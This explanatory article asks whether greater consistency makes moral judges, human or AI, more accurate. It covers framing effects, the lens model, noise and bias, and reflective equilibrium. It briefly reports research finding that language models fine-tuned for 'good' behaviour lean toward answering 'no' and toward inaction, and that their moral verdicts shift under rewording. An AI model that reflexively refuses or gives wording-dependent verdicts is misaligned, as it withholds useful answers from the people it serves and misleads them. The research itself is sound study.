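# Whether greater consistency makes a moral judge more accurate

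## What consistency and accuracy mean for a moral judge

A moral judge is any person, institution or AI system that gives verdicts on what is right or wrong, such as a parent, a hospital ethics committee or a chatbot that someone asks for advice. It is consistent when its verdicts do not conflict, and accurate to the extent that they are correct. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers have all tried to make moral judges more consistent, partly because anyone can check consistency, while there is no agreed way to check correctness. Whether a more consistent judge is also right more often is a separate and disputed question.

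404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* covers experiments by Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder. It gives the example of being on an important call while your roommate is having a serious problem. The typical language model in those experiments would answer "no" when asked whether to leave the call to help, and also "no" when asked whether to stay on the call rather than help. The gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models, all of which are now old.

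The two answers conflict, because you will either leave or stay. If exactly one course is right, a judge who says "no" to both questions has given one right answer and one wrong one, and you can't tell from the contradiction which is which. If the judge removes the conflict by answering "no, don't leave" and "yes, stay", both answers are right or both are wrong. The dispute is about which of these outcomes to expect when a judge becomes consistent.

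### Kinds of consistency

Stability means giving the same verdict when asked the same question again. A nurse who says on Monday that the last kidney should go to the mother of three, and says so again on Thursday, is stable. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured stability by showing about 400 people pairs of hypothetical kidney patients over three to five sessions and asking who should get the only kidney. They repeated six of the pairs twice in every session. A person's stability on a pair is the share of times they picked their usual choice, so it runs from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1. On average, people changed their answer 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour.

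Invariance means giving the same verdict when only morally irrelevant features change, such as wording or order. Someone who thinks you should help the roommate under both versions of the question is invariant, even though they must answer "yes" to one version and "no" to the other. The irrelevant feature can be as small as the labels on the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changing these labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

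To apply this definition, somebody must first decide what is irrelevant. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) gave the footbridge dilemma (may you push a man to his death to stop a trolley that will kill several others?) to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The model answered yes 7% of the time to "Should I push?" and 92% of the time to a version that asked whether pushing is morally permissible. Some of this difference is probably a framing effect, a change of verdict that comes from rewording a case without changing its facts, since the model also kept answering "yes" to a related dilemma after Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". But an act can be permissible without being what you should do, so a careful judge could answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second without contradiction.

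Besides invariance, a moral judge therefore needs sensitivity, which means changing the verdict when a morally relevant feature of the case changes. A magistrate who finds for the landlord in every dispute is invariant to rewording but has no sensitivity. In practice, relevant changes are hard to separate from irrelevant ones. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and added small details such as the narrator admitting to having reacted this way before. Models then blamed the narrator more. They may have been swayed by rhetoric or responded to new evidence, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva concede that the added line is both rhetoric and evidence.

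Structural consistency means that verdicts together obey logical rules. Researchers most readily test transitivity, the rule that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a violation with three military targets that differ only in the collateral damage. Striking A makes civilians watch soldiers die, striking B wrecks an ally's tanks, and striking C destroys a religious site. A judge calls A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. Each verdict may have a decent justification, but the three can't all come from a ranking by wrongness. If u(x) is a number for how wrong option x is, the judge needs u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), and no numbers satisfy that.

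A set of views is coherent when its judgments, principles and background beliefs not only avoid conflict but also support and explain one another. For example, someone might condemn reading a sister's diary and also condemn an employer who reads the staff's letters, explain both judgments by a principle about privacy, and support that principle with a belief about how being watched affects people. Philosophers who follow John Rawls seek this kind of coherence through reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting judgments and principles to each other until they agree.

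A judge can have any one of these and lack another. GPT-4.1, in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, gave the same verdict three times out of three on 96.1% of the stories, but changed it 17.2% of the time when they retold the story from another point of view. That is stability without invariance. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found the same pattern in the moral ratings of ten more recent models: typically about 90% of the variation across differently worded rating questions came from the wording, and only about 10% from plain repetition. (Simple paraphrase is a milder test. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families kept their verdict on at least nine of ten reworded pairs.)

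The military judge could make the same circular judgments every day and under every wording, and so be stable and invariant without having a transitive ranking. A judge can also be transitive without being invariant. On one set of moral violations, the chatbot Grok produced a transitive ranking of seven kinds of wrong. When Wasson and colleagues swapped which option came first in each pair, Grok produced another transitive ranking, nearly the reverse of the first. Someone whose opinions on lying, taxation and euthanasia have nothing to do with each other will never be caught in a contradiction, but they don't have a coherent view either. A convert to Marx or Nietzsche may have one coherent outlook before the conversion and another after it, so their views can be coherent at both times with little stability between them.

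### What "accurate" can mean in ethics

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct by a stated standard. Stating the standard is unnecessary in arithmetic but important in ethics, where three standards are in use.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts, that a claim is true if it gets the facts right, and that at least some moral claims are true. Many realists add that these facts don't depend on what anyone thinks. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares agreeing that an action is right to agreeing that a bomb is safe, which doesn't affect whether the bomb is safe. By this standard, a careful and honest judge can still be mistaken, even if everyone else agrees.

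An experimenter who accepts realism has no answer key, but can measure a minimum number of errors. If a judge contradicts itself on 20 out of 100 mirrored pairs like the roommate questions, and each pair has exactly one right course, then each contradictory pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, whatever the moral facts are. So at least 20 of the 200 answers are wrong and at least 20 are right. The other 160 could all be right or all be wrong, so the total number of errors could be anywhere from 20 to 180.

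Constructivists tie moral truth to a procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) says that normative truths are not independent of "what rational agents would agree to under some specified conditions of choice". On this view, a verdict is accurate if suitable reflection would endorse it. Nobody can run the ideal procedure, but an experimenter can bring people closer to it and see which verdicts they keep. Rawls's account of considered judgments, which people make with confidence and in conditions that favour judging well, is a partial guide to doing this. According to the same encyclopedia's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the judge should be reasonably well informed, should not be scared or upset, and should not stand to gain or lose from the result.

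If suitable reflection includes removing contradictions, conflicting verdicts cannot all meet this standard, so part of the link between consistency and accuracy holds by definition. A realist cannot rely on that definition and has to show that making one's views more consistent brings them closer to a truth independent of them. Even for the constructivist, consistency does not guarantee accuracy, because a consistent set of views may still differ from the set that the specified agents would accept.

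Most experiments use a stand-in for the correct answer, such as the consensus of experts, the majority view of the public, or an answer that some text supplies. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish two abilities that researchers measure this way and often conflate. The first is predicting the probability P(j | q, π) that a population π gives judgment j on question q. The second is deriving a verdict validly from the principles of a given moral theory T and the relevant features of the case. A judge can have either ability without the other. A model could match the public's answers perfectly without being able to justify any of them, or apply utilitarianism faultlessly and disagree with the public wherever the public is not utilitarian.

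Stand-ins for the right answer let a researcher score a judge's accuracy. For example, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, ask models for the moral of a classical fable and check the reply against a reference moral. They measure separately how often verdicts flip when the options swap places. What the accuracy score means depends on how good the stand-in is. A majority can be wrong, and it also changes over time. A judge that reproduced every answer the kidney participants gave in their first session would miss some of the answers the same people gave a week later.

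Some philosophers think there is no moral truth for the stand-in to represent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, error theorists hold that nothing has the property of being morally wrong, so every claim that something is wrong is untrue. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) concludes that if moral realism is false, benchmarking ethics is impossible, because there is no ground truth to compare a model with. That seems too strong, since a score against public opinion still measures agreement with public opinion, and a constructivist has a standard of correctness without realist facts. The objection does apply to anyone who presents agreement with a survey as moral truth.

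### Noise and systematic error

Moral judges make two kinds of error, noise and bias, and a consistency check catches noise much better than bias. Noise is variation in verdicts that follows no relevant feature of the case. Bias, or systematic error, shifts verdicts in the same direction across many cases, so averaging them does not remove it.

In ten hypothetical cases, an employer reads a worker's private letters out of curiosity, and the correct verdict by the stated standard is assumed to be "wrong" (W) in all ten. Four invented judges each go through the cases twice, marking each act as wrong (W) or permissible (P).

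| Judge | First round | Second round | Correct, each round | Same verdict both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: consistent and right | WWWWWWWWWW | WWWWWWWWWW | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Boris: consistent and wrong | PPPPPPPPPP | PPPPPPPPPP | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Carla: scattered around the right answer | WWPWWWWPWW | WWWWPWWWWP | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Dmitri: scattered around a wrong answer | PPWPPPPWPP | PPPPWPPPPW | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

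The last column alone does not distinguish Ana from Boris, or Carla from Dmitri. Carla has only noise, Boris has only a lean, and Dmitri has both. If Carla and Dmitri became consistent by always giving their usual verdict, Carla would go from eight correct to ten. Dmitri would go from two to none, because Dmitri was right only when departing from that usual verdict.

Real judges mix the two forms. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that the models in Cheung, Maier and Lieder's experiments had a pull towards the word "no" and another towards inaction. Huang's arithmetic shows why these behave differently. Let p₊ be the chance that a judge favours leaving the call when "yes" is the answer that favours it, and p₋ the chance when "no" is. Say they are 0.3 and 0.9. The difference, p₊ − p₋ = −0.6, is the pull of the word, and p₊ + p₋ − 1 = 0.2 is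 the judge's lean towards leaving once the word has cancelled out. A researcher can therefore remove the pull of "no" by asking both ways and combining the answers. A pull towards inaction lowers both chances, so it remains in the 0.2 after this correction. Whether it counts as an error depends on the standard, since many people hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

A change of verdict can also reflect further thought rather than noise. Keswani and colleagues point out that the stability score does not distinguish a participant who switches patients out of fatigue from one who switches after thinking harder about the case. Training participants not to switch would improve the first person's judgments but might make the second's worse.

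### Three views of the link

Psychologists and statisticians who study human error have argued that a judge whose verdicts vary for no reason is making avoidable mistakes, so greater consistency removes arbitrary error. Defenders of reflective equilibrium often make the stronger claim that when judgments, principles and background beliefs support one another, their coherence is itself evidence that they are correct. Critics of both views reply that a perfectly consistent judge can be thoroughly wrong. The philosopher Richard Brandt pressed this objection in 1979 by asking why anyone should find the starting judgments credible.

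## The view that consistency removes arbitrary error

A judge who gives conflicting answers about one case, as in the roommate example, must be wrong at least once. Often the answer changed because of something irrelevant to the case, such as tiredness or the wording of the question. People who think consistency improves moral judgment expect the judge to be right more often once such influences are removed.

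Most people answer a moral question only once, so they never openly contradict themselves. The argument still applies to them, as Demaree-Cotton explains in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (2014). People are more likely to approve of diverting a runaway trolley when the question mentions saving five workmen than when it mentions killing one. Someone who would approve under the first description and object under the second can be right under only one of them, even if they hear only one.

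Consistency across two descriptions of a case removes arbitrary error only if the descriptions don't differ in any way that matters morally and the case has one right answer. If two rescue plans are equally good, you can pick one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake.

### How strongly framing sways people

The best-known evidence comes from a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, which *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) reproduces in full. Participants chose between two programmes to combat a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. Some read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that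 nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The programmes are the same in both versions, but 72% of participants preferred the certain option in the first version and only 22% in the second.

If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the participants would have chosen differently under the other description. If one programme is morally better, these people would be right under one description and wrong under the other, so at least a quarter of all the answers would be wrong.

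Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), found that training in philosophy made no detectable difference to the effect of wording. They gave close copies of the disease problem to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 academics from other fields. Among the philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths and 32% when they were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other academics were 83% and 43%.

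The same people also rated trolley cases from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). In one case, someone flipped a switch so that a runaway boxcar would kill one person instead of five. In another, someone pushed a hiker into the boxcar's path to save the five, and a variant had the victim dropped through a trapdoor. People who saw the switch case first gave it an average rating of 3.2, while people who had just rated pushing or dropping gave it 4.2. When the switch case came first, 24% of participants rated switching and pushing the same, compared with 45% when the push case came first.

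An effort to be consistent may explain part of this order effect. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker, and who sees the resemblance between the cases, may rate flipping the switch more harshly to match. Someone who starts with the switch has no earlier rating to match. Both can end up with consistent ratings, but those ratings depend partly on the random order in which the experimenter presented the cases.

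Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to shrink these effects by telling half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and by making them wait 15 seconds before answering. This doubled the median time on the first trolley case, from 49 to 98 seconds, but did not reduce the framing and order effects. They also didn't find smaller effects among philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had a stable opinion, though these groups were too small to rule out a modest reduction. So even if consistency makes people more accurate, a minute's reflection probably won't make them more consistent. Later studies have confirmed the findings on philosophers, according to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*.

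Some psychologists doubt that the participants were making a mistake. David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain option is better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have the same effect regardless of the order in which people see the problems, but answers moved towards an even split when the problem came second. They add that experts would know the numbers are meant to be exact. They concede that another rational explanation might be found.

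The disease problem is also an extreme case. McDonald and colleagues pooled 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that compared positive and negative descriptions of the same moral choice. When different people saw each description, the average effect was 0.5 standard deviations. It fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias (journals prefer to print positive results). On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, an effect of 0.5 would mean that roughly 60% say "yes" under one description and 40% under the other, while an effect of 0.22 would mean roughly 55% and 45%.

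Demaree-Cotton thinks the evidence does not show that an effect of this size makes moral judgment unreliable. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man selling a car lies to the buyer about a defect. When participants read the version with a stranger as the buyer first and the version with a friend last, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse. When the order was reversed, 66% did. Demaree-Cotton subtracts 66 from 88 and concludes that the order determined the verdict of 22% of people, while the other 78% would have said the same either way. According to McDonald and colleagues, the same method led Demaree-Cotton to conclude that around 80% of the moral intuitions in such studies do not change.

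But subtraction gives only the smallest possible number of people who would change their minds. A difference of 22 people in every 100 could mean that 22 would stop thinking the lie to the friend was worse and nobody would start, or that 34 would stop and 12 would start, making 46 changes of mind. Partly for this reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that researchers can't measure the extent of framing effects without showing both versions to the same people.

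Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that framing can change how strongly people hold a view even when it doesn't change the view itself. The philosopher Joshua May argues that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, dispute May's estimates and argue that framing would be a problem even if those estimates were right. Part of this disagreement is about how much error people should tolerate, which depends on the stakes. A one-in-ten chance of error may be fine when deciding whether to forgive a late reply, but not when deciding whether to take a child from its parents.

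Framing effects have held up even as psychologists gave up on many similar findings. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) distinguishes framing effects from priming, the supposed power of barely noticeable cues to influence people's judgments.

### The lens model equation

Framing experiments can establish a minimum number of errors, but they can't show how much more accurate a judge would be without the inconsistency. Measuring that requires questions with known answers, and psychologists have mostly used predictions. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviews dozens of such studies. In one, 98 psychology graduate students forecast other students' first-year grades from written profiles, each containing ten pieces of information, or "cues".

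Researchers analyse these forecasts with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed. They fit two formulas, each a weighted sum of the cues. One formula comes as close as possible to the actual grades, and the other comes as close as possible to the forecasts that one person made. The lens model equation then splits the person's accuracy into parts:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

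Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, explain the terms, all of which are correlations:

- r_a is the person's accuracy, here the correlation between forecasts and actual grades. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster, 0 for a useless one, and negative for one who tends to get the order backwards.
- R_e is the correlation between the first formula's output and the actual grades. If grades depend heavily on luck, R_e is low and no forecaster who relies on these cues can do well.
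- R_s is the correlation between the second formula's output and the person's own forecasts. It is 1 if the person weighs the cues in exactly the same way every time.
- G is the correlation between the outputs of the two formulas. It is high if the person gives most weight to the cues that matter most.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the person notices something useful that the formulas miss, such as a telling remark in a reference.

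The equation is true by algebra, however the forecaster arrives at a forecast. Each forecast is the sum of a formula's output and a remainder, and so is each grade. Fitting the formulas leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with the cues, so the forecasts and grades can correlate only if the two outputs correlate or the two remainders do. If the forecasts and grades are each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the outputs have standard deviations R_s and R_e, and the remainders have √(1 − R_s²) and √(1 − R_e²). Multiplying the outputs' standard deviations by their correlation, G, gives the first term, and multiplying the remainders' standard deviations by their correlation, C, gives the second.

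If a judge has G = 0.8 and R_s = 0.7 on a task with R_e = 0.8 and C = 0, the judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.45. If the judge starts weighing the cues the same way every time, R_s rises to 1 and accuracy rises to 0.64. The whole gain comes from applying the same opinions about students more consistently.

Now suppose that G is −0.3, perhaps because the judge believes that students with excellent marks are about to burn out. Accuracy is about −0.17 when R_s is 0.7 and −0.24 when R_s is 1. Perfect consistency makes this judge less accurate, because the earlier inconsistency had weakened the effect of a bad policy.

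Greater consistency can also make a good judge less accurate. When R_s reaches 1, the second term becomes zero, and accuracy no longer benefits from anything the judge knew that the formula left out. If the first judge had C = 0.5, accuracy would have been 0.66 before the change, slightly higher than the 0.64 afterwards.

R_s also differs somewhat from stability. A judge might follow the rule "ignore the exam result if the student was ill that day" and give the same answer each time a case is repeated, but R_s would still be below 1 because no weighted sum of the cues reproduces that rule.

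### Replacing judges with formulas

If inconsistency is what limits people's accuracy, a formula fitted to someone's past judgments should be more accurate than the person. The formula keeps the average weight the person gives each factor but leaves out the variation from case to case. Psychologists call this bootstrapping. In the lens model, the formula's accuracy is G × R_e, where G is the correlation between the formula's predictions and those of the best-fitting linear model of the outcome, and R_e is the correlation between that model's predictions and the outcome itself.

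Karelaia and Hogarth collected 78 papers covering 259 tasks and nearly 320,000 judgments. The average values were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e and 0.80 for R_s, close to those of the judge in the first example. People's accuracy averaged 0.55, and the formulas would have reached 0.64. The 0.64 is somewhat inflated because the researchers calculated it from the same cases they used to fit the formulas.

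The average gain was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts, whose judgments contained more useful knowledge that the formulas missed. Experts were also more consistent than novices once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for differences between tasks, but not by enough to make them measurably more accurate. Information about how the cues related to the outcome helped people learn, but they found no evidence that showing people the weights they had been using helped.

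Consistency improved accuracy so reliably partly because people's judgments seldom pointed in the wrong direction. The lowest average G in any task was −0.01, so although some individuals may have done worse, judges did not, on average, lean clearly the wrong way in any task. Much of the disagreement about consistency is over whether this also holds for moral questions.

Kaufmann and Wittmann's later review left out studies in which participants could learn from feedback, since people rarely get much of it in real life. Formulas were more accurate than the judges they copied in 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. Results varied a lot between tasks. The gain was 0.17 for graduate students forecasting grades, but when clinicians estimated IQ from inkblot tests, the formulas did worse than the clinicians by as much as 0.17.

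In this review too, novices gained more than experts (0.12 against 0.03). But when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems, experts gained slightly more, so it isn't clear who benefits more. The tasks most like ethics are the four in which the "right answer" was itself somebody's opinion, such as another doctor's view of how ill a patient was. The average gain in these was 0.03, with a margin of error from −0.19 to 0.25, too wide to show whether the formulas helped.

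Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, compared experts with formulas that used random weights. The experts were psychologists with doctorates who had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. They had scored each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. For each formula, Yu and Kuncel drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5 and used them to combine the seven scores for every candidate. They did this 10,000 times for each of three samples. For comparison, they also drew new random weights for each candidate. The table shows how strongly each method's ratings correlated with supervisors' later ratings of job performance.

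| Method | Company A | Company B, 1980s sample | Company B, 1990s sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Random weights, the same for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Equal weights | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Best-fitting weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The consistent random formulas beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs at Company A and in every run for both Company B samples. At Company B, the psychologists did about as well as someone who changes their mind about what matters from one candidate to the next.

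This is the most impressive result in favour of consistency, but the formulas were not entirely random. The psychologists supplied the seven scores, so the formulas relied on their expertise about each quality and replaced only the last step. Yu and Kuncel had good reason to expect that all seven qualities would help in the job, so they made every weight zero or above, and no formula ever counted leadership against a candidate. If they had also chosen the plus and minus signs by coin toss, every formula with a correlation of 0.3 would have had an equally likely mirror image with −0.3, and the average would have been zero, however consistently they applied each formula. Consistency made up for not knowing how much each quality matters only because the formulas already reflected which qualities were good.

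### When removing noise backfires

Statisticians have a more general argument for reducing noise. Suppose that the fair compensation for some broken promise is $60, and a judge awards $60 half of the time and $100 the other half. The average award is $80, so the judge has a bias of $20. Each award is also $20 away from the judge's own average. Any single error is the bias plus the distance from the average. If you square the errors and take the mean, the two parts separate, because the distances above and below the average cancel out:

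mean squared error = bias² + noise

Noise here is the variance, the average squared distance from the judge's own mean. For this judge, squared bias plus noise is 400 + 400 = 800. A judge who always awarded $80 would have an error of 400. As long as the bias stays the same, less noise means less error by this measure, even for a heavily biased judge. The same reasoning supports complaints about courts that give different sentences for the same crime. It also supports averaging several people's opinions, although averaging removes only the errors that those people do not share.

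Whether consistency reduces error depends on how the judge becomes consistent. Awarding $80 every time removes the noise because $80 is the judge's average. Suppose the judge instead repeats whatever award came first. Half of such judges will always award $60 and half $100. Each will be consistent, but their expected squared error will still be 800. The people who adjusted their rating of the switch to fit their rating of the push may have done something similar.

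The compensation example also shows that a smaller squared error doesn't always mean more correct verdicts. The judge who wavered got the award exactly right half the time, while the judge who always says $80 never does. This hardly matters with money, because $80 is closer to $60 than $100 is. But many moral questions need a yes or a no, which can't be averaged. The closest substitute for averaging is to always give your most frequent answer, which would help Carla, who was usually right, and hurt Dmitri, who was usually wrong. The same judge can also be usually right on some cases and usually wrong on others.

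Take two judges, Elena and Farid, who each face ten yes-or-no cases.

| Judge | Chance of being right | Correct on average, while wavering | Correct when always giving the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elena | 0.8 on seven cases, 0.3 on three | 65% | 70% |
| Farid | 0.8 on four cases, 0.4 on six | 56% | 40% |

When Elena becomes consistent, she gains 0.2 of a correct answer on each of the seven cases and loses 0.3 on each of the other three, for a net gain of 0.5. Farid gains 0.2 on each of four cases but loses 0.4 on each of the other six, for a net loss of 1.6. Farid was right more often than not before he became consistent, so a decent overall record does not guarantee that consistency will help. For it to help, the judge has to be usually right on enough of the individual cases.

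A partial fix can also be misleading. If Farid answered each question three times and went with the majority, his score would rise from 56% to 57%. With nine answers it would fall to 55%, and with more it would keep falling towards 40%. At first the gains on the four good cases outweigh the losses on the six bad ones, but there is soon little room to improve on the good ones.

Researchers who studied forecasters could check for this kind of problem because they had grades, bankruptcies or supervisors' ratings to compare the forecasts with. Moral questions usually have no such measurable outcome, so nobody can calculate G for a judge of euthanasia cases or identify the six cases Farid usually gets wrong.

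## The view that coherence is evidence of correctness

Without a measurable outcome, someone who judges a moral question can usually check the verdict only against other beliefs. Many philosophers think this checking still brings the judge closer to the right answer. The method they use is reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

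### From logic to justice

Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s to answer the question of why anyone should trust a logical rule of inference. He answered that we test rules against the inferences we are willing to make, and test those inferences against the rules. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't amend.

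For example, "if all As are Bs, then some As are Bs" seems like a safe rule until you apply it to "all trespassers pay a fine" on land where nobody trespasses. You can repair the rule by adding that there must be at least one A. In other cases, you should reject the inference instead. Gamblers who expect tails after five heads should drop that expectation once they accept that the tosses of a fair coin don't affect one another. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, note that Goodman admitted the procedure was circular. He thought the circle was harmless, because agreement between rules and inferences is the only justification either can have.

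John Rawls brought the method into ethics and named it "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls asked which principles of justice people would choose if they didn't know their own talents, social position or idea of a good life. He then compared those principles with our considered judgments. If the two clash, we can change either the conditions of the imagined choice or our judgments. Rawls treated even our firmest convictions, such as the belief that racial discrimination is unjust, as only provisionally fixed.

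Knight (2017), in a chapter also called *Reflective Equilibrium*, thinks Rawls was wrong to leave out judgments that people make hesitantly. Suppose you are certain that the state should protect people from terrorism, and less certain that people have rights to privacy, to a public trial and to a limit on detention before trial. If you drop the less certain judgments at the outset, your principles will allow almost any breach of civil rights in the name of security, even though most of your judgments oppose that. Knight would include all the judgments and expect the less certain ones to be revised more readily.

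### One example from start to finish

Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine a woman, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. The table shows her convictions before and after reflection, and the principle she settles on.

| Topic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard work | It deserves a reward | It entitles people to a reward |
| Tax | It should provide a good life for everyone | It should pay for education and healthcare |
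| Parents | Who they are shouldn't affect your chances in life | No change |
| Economic freedom | Nobody should interfere with people's choices unless they harm others | Interference is also acceptable when choices create so much inequality that opportunities are no longer fair |
| Poverty | Nobody should suffer it when there is enough for all | People may suffer it as a result of their own free choices |
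| The US economy | It is unjust | Set aside |
| Principle | Everyone has fair access to social advantage and keeps what they *deserve*, under rules that most benefit the worst-off | Everyone has fair access to social advantage and keeps what they are *entitled to*, under the same rules |

Oona begins by examining her judgments. She realises that she may think the US economy is unjust only because she envies the very rich or doesn't understand how the system works, so she sets that judgment aside.

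She then considers two principles. One is the utilitarian principle that resources should be divided to maximise total well-being in the long run. This explains why the rich should pay tax, since Oona believes the poor gain more from money than the rich lose. But it clashes with her views on hard work and economic freedom, because maximising well-being may mean taking what people have earned. The other principle, the one in the table, is close to Rawls's. It fits those two views better, but it guarantees everyone only a good start in life, whereas Oona thinks tax should provide a good life.

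She then asks herself why hard-working people should pay for others to spend their lives surfing, and gives up her judgment that tax must provide a good life for everyone.

Oona's beliefs about free will are harder to reconcile with her principle about what people deserve. She thinks that prior causes determine everything we do, and that this rules out moral responsibility. If so, nobody deserves anything. She trusts her ethics more than her metaphysics, so she is willing to revise the metaphysics. Then she comes across an argument that people can be entitled to something without deserving it, as a lottery winner is entitled to the prize. She replaces "deserve" with "entitled to" in her principle, and most of the conflict disappears. Her principle, judgments and background beliefs now agree, and she can stop revising them until a new conflict arises.

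Only one of Oona's six convictions stayed the same, so the method can do much more than make minor adjustments. But at each step she kept whichever belief she found more convincing, so whether the changes made her more accurate depends on whether those beliefs were also more likely to be true.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In narrow reflective equilibrium, you look for principles that match the judgments you started with, changing those judgments only slightly. The result is an orderly summary of your opinions. In wide reflective equilibrium, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories, such as those about human psychology, society and the self.

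A background theory can change a moral view that seems unrelated to it. Rawls assumed that people are fundamentally separate, so that a benefit to you can't make up for a harm to me. Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between people were much less deep, which makes such trade-offs easier to accept and so supports utilitarianism. Someone who comes to agree with Parfit about personal identity may therefore have to reconsider their views on taxation.

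Nobody can fully reach wide reflective equilibrium, because that would require considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument. Rawls himself compared his theory with only a few familiar rivals, and Oona compared two principles she had learned from podcasts.

Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, noticed that background theories add nothing if they depend on the judgments they are supposed to support. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, you are convinced that nobody should be very badly off, and you adopt a principle of justice to that effect. You then also argue for the principle on the grounds that nobody should be badly off except through their own free choice, and that nobody ever makes a free choice. But if you deny free choice only because you are convinced that nobody should be very badly off, this argument gives the principle no additional support.

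Daniels's independence constraint rules this out by requiring that background theories not rest on the same judgments as the principles they support. D. W. Haslett objected that people could satisfy the constraint artificially by holding back some judgments and using them later to support a background theory. Knight replies in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that this wouldn't work, because a judgment that supports the principles counts towards them whenever it is introduced, so it can't also be used to support the background theory.

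Michael DePaul thinks the constraint is unnecessary, because anyone who invents background beliefs to suit their moral judgments isn't following the method. But people can count a judgment twice without meaning to. Daniels also worried that a principle might match all your judgments so far by coincidence, as a false scientific generalisation might match all the observations so far. Support from a separate theory makes such a coincidence less likely.

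The constraint still allows two beliefs that are logically separate but have the same origin. Suppose Oona's father taught her both that hard work deserves a reward and that people freely choose how hard to work. Neither belief rests on the other, so she can use the second as background support for a principle about the first. But if her father was a poor guide to such things, both beliefs may be wrong for the same reason.

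### Why fit might be evidence of truth

David Brink, a moral realist, argued in 1989 that coherence can be evidence of moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. A natural objection is that coherence among your opinions is evidence only about your opinions. Brink replied that a coherent outlook must include second-order beliefs as well as moral opinions. Second-order beliefs are beliefs about how reliable your other beliefs are, and they need support from theories about people and morality.

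For example, you might learn from psychology that people reason badly when frightened, and believe that morality involves giving fair weight to everyone's interests. You would then have a reason to trust the judgments you make calmly, with good information, and after imagining how everyone involved would be affected. On this view, if your moral beliefs fit together and you can also explain why you would tend to get such things right, the fit is some evidence that the beliefs are correct.

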